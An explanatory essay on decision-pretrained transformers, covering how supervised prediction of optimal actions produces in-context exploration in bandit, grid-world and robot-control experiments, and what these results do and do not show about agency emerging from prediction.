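# What supervised decision pretraining shows about agency emerging from prediction

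## What is a decision-pretrained transformer, and why does it bear on agency?

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to predict the best action in a decision problem. Its input is the current situation and a record of actions already tried in that problem, with the rewards that followed. Its output is a probability for each available action. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They then used the network's predictions to choose actions in problems where the record started empty. The system tried out the options and settled on good ones, and in simple problems it did so about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose.

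DPTs bear on a dispute about where agency in AI systems can come from. Many systems are first trained to match given data, with no reward for bringing about any outcome. Some people think such training can only produce a predictor, while others think it can produce an agent. Large language models are hard to use as a test because their training text is full of people pursuing goals, and nobody can say exactly what a given model learned from it. The DPTs in the original experiments are tiny by comparison, with four layers, and the experimenters generated every training example.

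### Bandits, exploration and regret

The simplest decision problem in this literature is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one of several headlines and records whether the visitor clicks. Each headline is an arm, and a click is a reward of 1. Each headline has its own fixed click probability, which the site's owners do not know. They see only the visitor's response to the headline shown, so they cannot tell how that visitor would have responded to another.

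That restriction makes the problem hard. An algorithm can exploit, by choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence, or explore, by choosing an arm not known to be best and learning about it. An algorithm that only exploits can get stuck on a worse arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this with three arms that pay out with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy algorithm always takes the arm with the highest estimated payout, and in this example it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst arm first and gets a payout twice in a row. Its estimate for that arm is now 0.75, while the other two remain at 0.5. Further pulls move the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the algorithm will probably never try the other arms and learn that they are better.

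The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best arm from the start. Slivkins defines it after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. The stuck greedy algorithm adds 0.2 to its regret in every round for as long as it runs. A good algorithm pays for some exploration early, and then its regret nearly stops growing.

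### Problems with states

In a bandit, an action only earns a reward, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) it also changes the state, the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Dark Room, one of the test problems Lee and colleagues used, is a small example. The agent starts in the corner of a 10-by-10 grid and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. One square is the goal. The agent observes its own position but not the goal, and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal square and 0 for every other step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

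An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, a starting point and a length. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Anyone who knows the goal square in Dark Room also knows the optimal policy, which is to walk there and stay. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and a single step. Regret also applies to MDPs, as the gap in expected total reward between the optimal policy and the policy in use, added up over episodes.

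Here, a "task" means one fully specified problem, such as a particular set of click probabilities or a particular goal square. A DPT trains on a distribution of tasks and must then handle a new one.

### Learning with fixed weights

Reinforcement learning normally handles a new task by acting, observing the reward, and adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that rewarded actions become more likely. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a policy that depends on the current state and a context, such as the history of interaction so far. Performance improves as the context fills with relevant experience. Because the weights don't change, all the adaptation has to happen in the forward pass, the single computation from input to output.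 The survey calls it a hypothesis that this computation amounts to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Researchers have two main ways of producing such a network. Reinforcement pretraining adjusts the weights to increase reward across many tasks. RL², an earlier system that Lee and colleagues use for comparison, is trained this way, and it is not very surprising if a network trained to maximise reward then pursues it. Supervised pretraining trains the network only to match target actions. The DPT is trained this way, which makes its behaviour more interesting for the question of agency.

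### The training recipe

Lee and colleagues build each training example in four steps:

1. Draw a task $\tau$ from the task distribution. In their basic bandit experiment a task has five arms, each with an average reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, plus random noise on every payout.
2. Draw an in-context dataset $D$ from that task. This is a list of up to $n$ transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The actions can come from random choice, from an expert or from some learning algorithm. For the bandits the experimenters picked arms at randomly drawn frequencies; for Dark Room they let a random policy wander for 100 steps.
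3. Draw a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, independently of the dataset. A bandit has only one state, so there is nothing to choose. In Dark Room it can be any square.
4. Attach the optimal-action label $a^{*}$, the action that the optimal policy for this task takes in the query state. For a bandit that is the arm with the highest true average. For Dark Room it is the next move on a path that first reaches the goal's row and then its column.

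In symbols, the four draws give the joint distribution

$$P_{\text{pre}}(\tau, D, s_{\text{query}}, a^{*}) = p(\tau)\;p(D\mid\tau)\;p(s_{\text{query}})\;\pi^{*}_{\tau}(a^{*}\mid s_{\text{query}}),$$

with one factor for each step. The label depends on the task and the query state, and not on what the dataset happens to contain. A random walk through Dark Room may never touch the goal, and the label will point towards the goal all the same. Whoever supplies the labels knows the task; the network sees only the dataset. *Transformers as Decision Makers*, a paper of the same year that fits DPT into a more general framework, makes the division of labour explicit: *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) has one algorithm collect the context and another supply the actions to be predicted.

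Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network $M_\theta$ to minimise

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{pre}}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_{\theta}\left(a^{*}\mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right).$$

Here $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of the dataset. The expression inside the sum is the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that shrinks as the network puts more probability on the label. If the best arm is arm 3 and the network gives it probability 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at probability 0.9 it is about 0.11.

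Because of the sum over prefixes, each example trains the network to predict the same label after one transition, after two, and so on up to $n$, which was 500 for the basic bandits. The network is therefore trained to predict from almost no evidence as well as from plenty. A transformer can make all these predictions in a single pass, because each transition enters as one item in a sequence and the output at position $j$ can depend only on the query state and the first $j$ items. There is also an output at position zero, before any transition. Lee and colleagues interpret it as the network's prior, meaning its probabilities for the best action without any information about the particular task.

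The experiments were modest in scale. The experimenters trained the basic bandit model on 100,000 examples. For Dark Room, they generated 100,000 datasets spread evenly over the 100 possible goal squares, trained on the datasets for 80 squares, and held back those for the other 20.

### The deployment loop

After training, the weights stay frozen. The experimenters draw a new task, whose reward function the network has no access to, and start with an empty dataset. In each round of a bandit task, the network turns the current dataset into a probability for each arm. A small program outside the network samples an arm from those probabilities and pulls it. The environment returns a reward, and the program appends the arm and the reward to the dataset. The network then runs again on the longer dataset, which may change its probabilities.

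If the first pull is arm 4 and the reward is low, the program adds that result to the network's input, and nothing else carries over to the next round. In an MDP such as Dark Room, the program adds results only at the end of each episode. For all 100 steps of an episode, the network works from the same record of earlier episodes, and only the state changes.

Lee and colleagues also run the network offline, where it receives a finished dataset that someone else collected. The program then takes the most probable action instead of sampling one from the network's probabilities. The two modes use the same weights but differ in where the data comes from and how the program turns probabilities into an action.

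*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) later extended the DPT recipe to hundreds of diverse tasks. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) restated it for bandits and found that trained DPTs follow the idealised theory of their behaviour less closely than their good performance suggests.

### What the training lacks

The loss contains no term for reward. Rewards appear in the network's input, and the experimenters use them to work out which action should be the label, but training never adjusts the weights to increase reward. If a bandit has three arms with average rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10, and the network gives the best arm probability 0.3, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.7 goes to the second arm or the third. Compared with always choosing the best arm, acting on these probabilities would lose an average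 of 0.007 reward per pull in the first case and 0.56 in the second. Reinforcement learning would treat the two cases very differently.

The network also never acts during training. Its predictions are used only to compute the loss. A wrong prediction about arm 3 does not cause anyone to pull arm 3, and the next transition in the dataset is already fixed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes passive learning, in which the data is given and the learner only has to generalise from it, from bandits, in which the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes. A DPT's training is entirely passive, whereas online the model itself collects the data that it must then predict from. Lee and colleagues list this among the mismatches between training and use.

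The DPT's training targets also contain no exploration to copy. In Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method, a transformer imitates the complete learning history of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including its early trial and error. A network trained on such histories can learn to explore by imitating the exploration in them. The DPT's labels come from a policy that already solves the task and has no need to explore. Its in-context datasets may well contain random actions, but the DPT is not trained to predict them.

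### A weak and a strong version of the claim

The claim that prediction can produce agents has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that training on a prediction loss can produce a model that behaves in a goal-directed way when deployed, meaning that its actions change with circumstances in ways that bring about a particular outcome. The strong version is that prediction by itself creates goals that the training data did not supply.

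The weak and strong versions are easy to confuse, and the DPT helps distinguish them. Even if the DPT fully met the weak version, that would be no evidence for the strong one, because every label in its training set already marks the action that leads to the most reward. The loss doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so if the experimenters had labelled each bandit with its worst arm, the same formula would have trained the network to predict that arm.

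The answer also depends on the sampling rule, which is separate from the network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that an agent explores automatically if it picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, because uncertainty leads it to try many different actions. Always taking the most probable action removes that source of variety, even though the weights are the same. This raises the question of whether the exploration belongs to the model alone or to the model together with the code that samples its actions.

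Whether a DPT is an agent depends on what counts as one. A definition based only on behaviour may readily include it. If the definition requires an internal representation of a goal, or actions chosen for their consequences, a falling regret curve cannot show that a DPT meets it. Lee and colleagues leave open what their findings imply for the language models that people increasingly use to make decisions.

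## What does the model do when its predictions are carried out as actions?

Lee and colleagues' DPT keeps its regret on new bandit problems about as low as standard exploration algorithms do. It also reaches new goals in a small grid world and adapts when the experimenters scramble the controls. The network has four layers and represents each input item as 32 numbers, which gives about 50,000 weights, excluding the input and output layers. The scaled-up Vintix II has 928 million weights, and its results on unfamiliar tasks are much more mixed.

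### Five-armed bandits

In the basic experiment, each payout is the arm's average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so one pull of an arm gives little information. If two arms average 0.6 and 0.5, a single pull of each makes the worse arm look better about 41% of the time.

Lee and colleagues ran the trained model on 200 new bandits for 500 pulls each and compared it with two algorithms designed for exploration. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n}$ to each arm's observed average, where $n$ is the number of times that arm has been pulled, and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm averaging 0.7 over 100 pulls has a total of 0.8, while an arm averaging 0.5 over 4 pulls has a total of 1.0, so UCB tries the less familiar arm. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value from each distribution,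 and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

The DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling without the help the experimenters gave those algorithms. They tried several sizes for UCB's bonus and kept the one that worked best. They gave Thompson sampling the correct noise level and starting assumptions with the correct mean and variance. The DPT had to learn all of this from its training examples.

The same network also did well offline, working from a finished dataset. The obvious rule here is to take the arm with the highest observed average, but one or two lucky pulls can make a bad arm look best. A more cautious rule, Lower Confidence Bound, subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which makes it less likely to choose arms with little data. The DPT clearly beat both rules and did as well as Thompson sampling.

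Lee and colleagues then changed the rewards. In one test they varied the noise level, and in another they replaced the bell-shaped reward distribution with Bernoulli rewards, which are always 0 or 1. The training data had only a noise level of 0.3 and no Bernoulli rewards. The model still performed well in both tests, and it was about as robust as Thompson sampling to the changes in noise. Both tests departed from training, but only mildly, because the task was still to find the best of five independent arms.

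This robustness may depend on how varied the training data is. Lee and colleagues mixed datasets with pulls spread across the arms and datasets with pulls concentrated on one randomly chosen arm. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports that DPTs trained on biased data tend to pick up spurious correlations, so they do well on problems like those in training but poorly on others, even in simple bandits. It proposes adding a curiosity component to pretraining and finds that this narrows the gap.

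### Linear bandits

The bandit results probably don't come from the model copying the exploration strategy of whatever algorithm collected its data, because the data in the basic experiment came from arms picked at random frequencies. A second experiment tests this more directly, with data from a competent algorithm that does not account for something important about the problem.

In a linear bandit, the arms are related. Each arm $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, each task $\tau$ has a hidden list of weights $\theta_\tau$, and the arm's average reward is the inner product of the two:

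$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,\tau]=\langle\theta_\tau,\phi(a)\rangle.$$

Suppose one arm has features (1, 0) and another has (2, 0). The second arm's average reward is then always twice the first's, and pulling either one gives information about both. Lee and colleagues used ten arms with two features each. An algorithm given the features has to estimate only two numbers for a new task, while one that treats the arms as unrelated has to estimate ten.

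The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The experimenters ran it for 200 pulls per dataset and built a million training examples. The DPT received the arms pulled and their rewards, but not the features, and the label was, as always, the best arm.

On new tasks, the model had much lower regret than the Thompson sampler that had collected its data. It came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB designed for linear bandits that, unlike the model, received the features. The model explores better than the sampler did, so it cannot simply be imitating the exploration in its datasets. It gets the missing information from the labels, which show across a million examples which arms tend to be best under the same conditions.

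The ten arms, however, had the same features in every task, in both training and testing, so the model could learn during training how these particular arms relate to each other. Lee and colleagues did not test it on arms with new features, where what it had learned about the old ones would presumably be of little use.

### Dark Room

The Dark Room tests used the 20 goal squares held back from training. In the offline test, the experimenters gave the DPT a record of 100 random steps in a room with one of these goals. The random policy that produced the records had an average reward of 1.1, and the DPT averaged 61.5 when it acted on them.

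The best possible score is a little over 90, because the average square is nine moves from the starting corner and an episode lasts 100 steps. The shortfall probably comes mostly from datasets in which the random policy never reached the goal, since no method could locate the goal from such data. When the dataset included a step onto the goal, Lee and colleagues observed that the model went straight there. With a dataset of expert behaviour, it scored close to the maximum.

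The experimenters compared decision pretraining with three other ways of learning a new task. The most similar is Algorithm Distillation, which imitates the learning history of a source algorithm instead of predicting optimal actions. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) states that Algorithm Distillation's training segments must cover several episodes for in-context learning to emerge. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out that, by imitating the source algorithm, the network tends to copy its inefficient behaviour too.

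Lee and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, as the source algorithm for Algorithm Distillation. To make Algorithm Distillation a strong competitor, they trained it to predict the action that PPO took 100 episodes later, which speeds up its improvement. It did well with expert data but fell behind the DPT with random data. This fits its training, which teaches it to do somewhat better than the behaviour in its context, but not necessarily to choose the best action straight away.

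Online, starting from an empty record, the DPT solved the new Dark Room tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation. It kept this advantage in a fairer test, in which both methods learned from the same PPO data. It also ended with a higher return than RL², a recurrent network trained on reward with PPO. PPO on its own, learning each task from scratch, made no significant progress in 40 episodes.

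Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. PPO needs about 100,000 steps to learn a Dark Room task, and 40 episodes amount to only 4,000, so it failed mainly because it had too little time. RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes, and its reported score is the one it reached after those four, whereas the DPT had 40 episodes to reach its final score. The result therefore shows that a model with no reward term in its loss can compete with one trained entirely on reward, but not that predicting optimal actions is generally better than training on reward.

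### Scrambled controls

A variant called Dark Room (Permuted) tests a kind of adaptation other than finding a goal. The goal always stays in the same corner, but the experimenters shuffle the effects of the five actions, so "left" might move the agent up and "stay" might move it right. The model has to use its record of what each action did to infer which of the 120 possible arrangements is in effect.

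Lee and colleagues tested the model on 20 arrangements that it had not seen in training. Offline, given 100 recorded steps, it followed the optimal policy every time and earned the optimal return of 83. Online, its performance jumped to near the optimum within a single episode once the record was enough to identify the arrangement.

This is stronger evidence of adaptation than a correct walk to a familiar corner would normally be. A fixed sequence of button presses that works under one arrangement fails under another, so the model's outputs must depend on the recorded effects of its actions. The experiment shows that the model can find new ways to reach a goal, but the goal is the same in every task.

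The model's size has surprisingly little effect on results like these. In offline Dark Room, Lee and colleagues varied the number of layers and attention heads and the width of the network, and performance hardly changed, apart from a slight drop with eight heads. Cutting the training data from 100,000 examples to 10,000 lowered performance.

### Images and stitched paths

Miniworld replaces the grid with a simulated 3D room, which the agent observes through colour images of 25 by 25 pixels. Each corner contains a box of a different colour, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it is near the correct box. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each episode lasts 50 steps. The DPT solved this problem offline from both random and expert data, and online it learned more efficiently than Algorithm Distillation and RL².

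However, Miniworld has only four tasks, one for each colour, and the model trained on all of them, so at test time it has to work out which of the four it faces. The experiment is evidence that the method can handle images, but not that it can handle new tasks.

Another variant of Dark Room has three possible tasks, and the training data contains expert demonstrations of two of them. At test time the model must solve the third, and its record again contains only demonstrations of the other two. Lee and colleagues report that it combined parts of the two demonstrated paths into a new path to the third goal, an ability known as stitching. The result is interesting but weak evidence, because they show only a plot of one path, without a success rate, and don't explain how the model could tell from this record where the third goal was.

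### How unfamiliar were the tasks?

Most of these test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. The basic bandits come from the same distribution in training and testing, except in the tests with altered rewards, and the linear bandits all have the same ten arms. In Dark Room, only the goal's position changes, while the room, the size of the reward and the rule for earning it stay the same. About four out of five of the squares around a new goal were themselves goals in training.

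The 20 held-out goals used to test the model in Dark Room also served as the validation set, the data experimenters use to check a model during development. If Lee and colleagues used those checks to choose settings, the test scores would be too favourable, though probably only slightly, because the model scored about the same on training goals and new goals.

The founding experiments show that the model can adapt to new instances of a familiar kind of problem. It did not simply memorise its answers, because it had no stored solution for a bandit with newly drawn average rewards, and no single walk through Dark Room reaches every goal quickly. The experiments don't show whether the method also works on new kinds of problems.

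### Hundreds of tasks

Researchers disagreed about whether in-context reinforcement learning would work at a larger scale. Ding, Cao and colleagues, in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, call distillation ineffective for this purpose and say RL² is effective but requires more resources. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues were more optimistic about Algorithm Distillation, which they scaled up to several domains in *Vintix*. Their model did well on its training tasks but had limited success on unseen tasks.

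For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues switched to the DPT recipe. They trained the model on about 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, driving, building heating and cooling, and industrial control. They held back 46 more tasks for testing.

The original DPT gives a probability to each of a handful of actions. A robot needs actions made of continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint, and there may be several good ones. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two sends it into the obstacle. Vintix II avoids this with flow matching, a method for generating samples from complicated distributions. During training, the procedure draws a random noise vector $x_0$, mixes it with the demonstrator's action $a^{*}$, and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

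$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v(h,x_t,t)-(a^{*}-x_0)\bigr\rVert^{2},\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a^{*}.$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction, $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture, and $h$ is the transformer's summary of the current situation and the context. To act, the system draws noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps to an action. Different noise can lead to a different action, so the system still samples its actions, as the original DPT does online. Its loss still has no reward term.

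Polubarov and colleagues score each task on a scale where 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is that of the demonstrator, the controller that supplied the labels. On the training tasks, starting with an empty record, the model improved over successive episodes in most domains. In four domains it was close to the demonstrator from the first episode. These high early scores are not evidence of exploration, because the model had hardly any experience of the task to learn from. It may have identified the task from its first observations, or had a policy that suited many tasks.

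The held-out tasks are more informative. The table shows how many of them had an online score of at least 0.8, based on the rounded per-task scores from Polubarov and colleagues.

| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks | Scored 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | Higher values of one control setting | 5 of 5 |
| CityLearn (building energy) | Different months of the year | 4 of 4 |
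| MetaDrive (driving) | Different road layouts | 4 of 4 |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | An aircraft model, a cable model and a quantum equation | 2 of 3 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather, after hot and cool weather in training | 7 of 11 |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | Six puzzles, chosen to be challenging | 1 of 6 |
| HumEnv (simulated human body) | A new pose and two new movements | 0 of 3 |
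| Meta-World (robot arm) | Five new manipulation tasks | 0 of 5 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Five new manipulation tasks | 0 of 5 |

Of the 46 tasks, 23 reach 0.8. The model does well on held-out tasks that are familiar ones with a different month, road or setting, but badly on those that need a different skill, such as putting an object into a bin or closing a box.

Two further tests fit this pattern. The model scored 85% without demonstrations on the robot-arm tasks from training when the goal was in new positions. Polubarov and colleagues also altered gravity by 10% and added viscosity in eleven simulations of moving bodies, and the model scored at least 0.8 on every one. A policy that ignored these changes might also do quite well, so the simulation scores don't establish that the model adapted to them.

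### What the model could do and what it could find out

A second set of results helps to explain the failures. Polubarov and colleagues repeated the tests on unseen tasks with up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in the context. In most domains this made little difference, but it changed the results for the robot arm considerably:

| Unseen robot-arm task | Empty record | With demonstrations |
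|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlock a door | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Insert the hand | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Pick an object from a bin | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three tasks, the model could produce the right movements, because it did so when the context showed them. It could not get the information it needed through its own trial and error. This difference matters for agency because a model given demonstrations has to infer what to do from an expert's behaviour, while a model starting from an empty record first has to generate useful experience. The original bandit results were surprising because the model could generate that experience. Polubarov and colleagues name weak exploration at test time as a limitation of such models.

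One reason not to read too much into the robot-arm failures is that some researchers consider it unrealistic to expect any system to adapt to these five tasks without extra information. A random movement almost never closes a box, and a model that never receives the relevant reward has little information about what to do. Lee and colleagues' tasks were far easier to explore, because every pull of a bandit arm returns a reward and Dark Room has only 100 squares.

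Some other failures seem to involve more than a lack of information. With an empty record, the model scored well below the random policy on two of the two-handed tasks, with −1.3 for closing a door outward and −1.0 for lifting a kettle. Demonstrations raised the kettle score to 0.0 but left the door score at −1.2. In ControlGym, the model scored 1.0 on the aircraft and the cable and −4.5 on the quantum equation. Novelty is not the only cause, because the model scored −17.5 on one of the aircraft models in its training set.

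The averages can hide such results. Polubarov and colleagues summarise each domain with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores before averaging. This makes the summary more stable, but it may leave out a disastrous result on a single task. Those results matter most when judging whether a system can be trusted with an unfamiliar task.

With demonstrations in the context, Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher than the first Vintix on the unseen robot-arm tasks and 17 points higher on the two-handed ones. But Vintix II also had 3.2 times as much training data and a new method of generating actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting optimal actions. Lee and colleagues' test with identical PPO data is better evidence about that effect, though it comes from a much simpler environment.

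The design also limits how unfamiliar a task can be. Each group of tasks with the same observation and action format has its own input and output layers, so the model cannot act in a format absent from training. One of the two-handed tasks had such a format, so Polubarov and colleagues had to score it as 0. They also point out that the model was trained on less than one token per weight, whereas research on language models suggests about 20. More data might therefore improve results, but nobody has yet shown that it would fix the weak exploration.

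## How does exploration arise from a loss that never rewards it?

A DPT explores because training on the prediction loss makes it spread probability over several actions when the data leave open which one is best, and because the people who deploy it choose to sample from those probabilities. If they always take the most probable action instead, the same weights can get stuck on a bad arm forever.

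### Why the best prediction is a probability

The network has only the in-context dataset to tell it which task it faces, so training examples with identical inputs can have different labels. Take the empty dataset, and suppose that arm 1 is the best arm in 70% of tasks and arm 2 in the other 30%. If the network gives arm 2 probability $q$, its average loss on these examples is

$$-0.3\log q-0.7\log(1-q).$$

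The average loss is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 1.39 at $q=0.01$. It is lowest at $q=0.3$, where it is 0.61. Because the network can't predict every label, the best it can do is assign each label a probability equal to how often it occurs.

The same holds for every input. Write $p(a)$ for the share of examples with a given input whose label is $a$, and $m(a)$ for the network's probability. The average loss then splits into two parts:

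$$-\sum_a p(a)\log m(a)\;=\;-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)\;+\;\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}.$$

Training cannot change the first part. The second measures the mismatch between $m$ and $p$, and it is zero only when they are equal.

Someone who knew the task $\tau$ could read the label off its optimal policy. For a network that sees only the dataset $D$ and the state $s$, the right probability is an average over tasks:

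$$P(a^{*}=a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^{*}_{\tau}(a\mid s).$$

Here $P(\tau\mid D)$ is the posterior probability of task $\tau$ given the data $D$. It equals the task's frequency in training times the probability of the recorded results under that task, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to 1.

Posterior sampling acts under uncertainty by drawing one task from the posterior and then acting optimally for that task. In bandits it is the same as Thompson sampling. Its probability of choosing action $a$ is exactly the sum above, so sampling from a perfect predictor's output has the same effect as posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a DPT as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task, and following that task's optimal policy. But the network need not contain a list of tasks or draw one from it, as long as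 its action probabilities match those of posterior sampling.

This is also why the method interests people who aren't concerned with agency. Calculating the posterior is usually intractable for complicated tasks, and Lee and colleagues present the DPT as a shortcut that learns to predict action probabilities directly from the dataset.

### Two arms

Suppose arm 1 pays out with probability 0.5 in every task. Arm 2 pays out with probability 0.9 in 30% of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. With no data, a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that arm 2 is the better arm.

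Now imagine pulling arm 2 once in each of 100 such tasks. The 30 good arms produce 27 payouts and 3 failures on average, and the 70 bad arms produce 7 payouts and 63 failures. Of the 34 payouts, 27 come from tasks where arm 2 is the best arm, so after one payout the probability is 27/34, or about 0.79. After one failure it is 3/66, or about 0.05. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

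| Results from arm 2 so far | Probability that arm 2 is best |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One payout | 0.79 |
| Two payouts | 0.97 |
| One payout and one failure | 0.30 |
| One failure | 0.05 |
| Two failures | 0.005 |

If the program samples from these probabilities, it first tries arm 2 after about three rounds on average. If arm 2 pays out, the program then chooses it about four times in five. If arm 2 fails, the program mostly returns to arm 1 but tries arm 2 again after 22 rounds on average, so one unlucky result does not rule out a good arm.

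Now suppose the program uses the same network but always takes the most probable action. In the first round that is arm 1, which has probability 0.7 against 0.3 for arm 2. Arm 1 pays out equally often in every task, so its results carry no information about arm 2. The probabilities therefore never change, and the program never tries arm 2. This loses 0.4 per round in 30% of tasks, or 0.12 per round on average across all tasks.

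Sampling loses more at first, an average of 0.168 in the first round, because it sometimes pulls arm 2 in tasks where arm 1 is better. By the third round its average loss is 0.111, below the average of 0.12 per round from taking the most probable arm. After five rounds its total loss is slightly lower, at 0.58 against 0.60, and the gap keeps growing. With only one decision to make, however, taking the most probable arm is better. This fits Lee and colleagues' practice of sampling online and taking the most probable action when the model works from a finished dataset.

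The program can still learn something if it always takes the most probable action. If arm 2 were the better arm in 70% of tasks, the program would start with arm 2 and learn about it. But it would switch to arm 1 for good as soon as arm 2's failures outnumbered its payouts. This would eventually happen in one in nine of the tasks where arm 2 is better, lowering the average payout over all tasks by about 0.03 per round.

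Sampling alone is not enough either. If an overconfident network gave arm 2 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the program would need 100 rounds on average to try it once. If the network gave 0.3 whatever the record contained, the program would never stop pulling the wrong arm some of the time. Exploration therefore depends on both the sampling rule and calibrated uncertainty, meaning probabilities that match the posterior as data come in. The loss supplies only the calibrated uncertainty. It does not raise arm 2's probability to account for the value of the information a pull would provide.

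Lee and colleagues' DPT matched bandit algorithms designed to explore, so *In-Context Curiosity* is too general when it states that a DPT lacks exploration because it learns only from a dataset collected in advance. Poor calibration may explain the claim, since biased training data could make a network put almost all its probability on one arm too early, and sampling would then produce very little exploration.

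### A loss that averages the uncertainty away

Some prediction losses discard the uncertainty about which action is optimal. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) derives what the best predictor does under three losses. With the DPT's loss, it performs posterior sampling. With squared error, a common choice when the action is a number, it outputs the average of the optimal actions under the posterior, and with absolute error it outputs their median. The average and the median are each a single action, so the predictor has no distribution to sample from.

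A made-up pricing problem shows how a network trained to predict the best price can fail to explore. A shop sets a price $p$ between 1 and 2 for each customer. In one kind of market, the chance of a sale is $2-p$, and the price that earns the most is 1. In the other, the chance is $0.8-0.2p$, and the best price is 2. Both markets are equally common, so a network trained with squared error outputs the average of the two best prices, 1.5. At that price, the chance of a sale is 0.5 in both markets, so sales give no evidence about which market the shop is in, and the network keeps outputting 1.5. If the network instead gave each of the two best prices a probability and the shop sampled from them, the results would soon reveal the market. A single sale at 2 would identify the second market, because nobody in the first pays that much.

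Wang and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur in both dynamic pricing and linear bandits, with the best predictor under squared error continuing to lose reward at a constant rate in every task. But they never observed it in their experiments. Their explanation is that a trained network differs slightly from the best predictor, and its errors act like random noise that provides some exploration. In the pricing problem, for example, an error that led to a price of 1.49 would produce slightly more sales in the first market than in the second, which would help the network tell them apart.

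### What Theorem 1 says

Lee and colleagues extend the argument from single choices to whole episodes. Their Theorem 1 compares the model with posterior sampling when both have the same dataset and act in the same task. For every possible sequence $e$ of states and actions in an episode,

$$\Pr(e\text{ under posterior sampling})=\Pr(e\text{ under the model}).$$

Posterior sampling starts here from the model's training distribution of tasks, so the theorem doesn't promise good behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of task.

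The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so its output equals the true conditional probability for every input. The second is compliance, which means that the actions in the in-context datasets depend only on what had been observed and not on private knowledge of the task. Under compliance, a given action has the same probability under every task once the record so far is fixed. These probabilities therefore cancel when the posterior is normalized, so the way the data was collected does not affect it. Lee and colleagues prove that any two compliant ways of collecting data that cover the same possibilities lead to the same ideal model. This helps explain why, in the linear bandits, training on data from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated did not hurt the model's performance.

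The third assumption requires training the network to read the states and actions from earlier in the same episode, as well as the dataset and the current state. Suppose a Dark Room agent starts in the bottom left corner, and its dataset leaves two equally likely goals, the top left and bottom right corners. Posterior sampling picks one corner and walks there. The original DPT, which doesn't read the episode's history, gives "up" and "right" half the probability each. If it goes up, its next output is split between "up", for the top left goal, and "down", because the labels for the other goal first return the agent to the bottom row. The model may therefore undo its own step and waste much of the episode.

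With the extra input, the model conditions on having gone up. That move would have been wrong if the goal were at the bottom right, so the model now puts all its probability on going up again. It follows one guess about the goal for the whole episode, as posterior sampling does.

Posterior sampling has proven regret bounds, so the theorem also implies that the ideal model's expected regret on tasks like those in training grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

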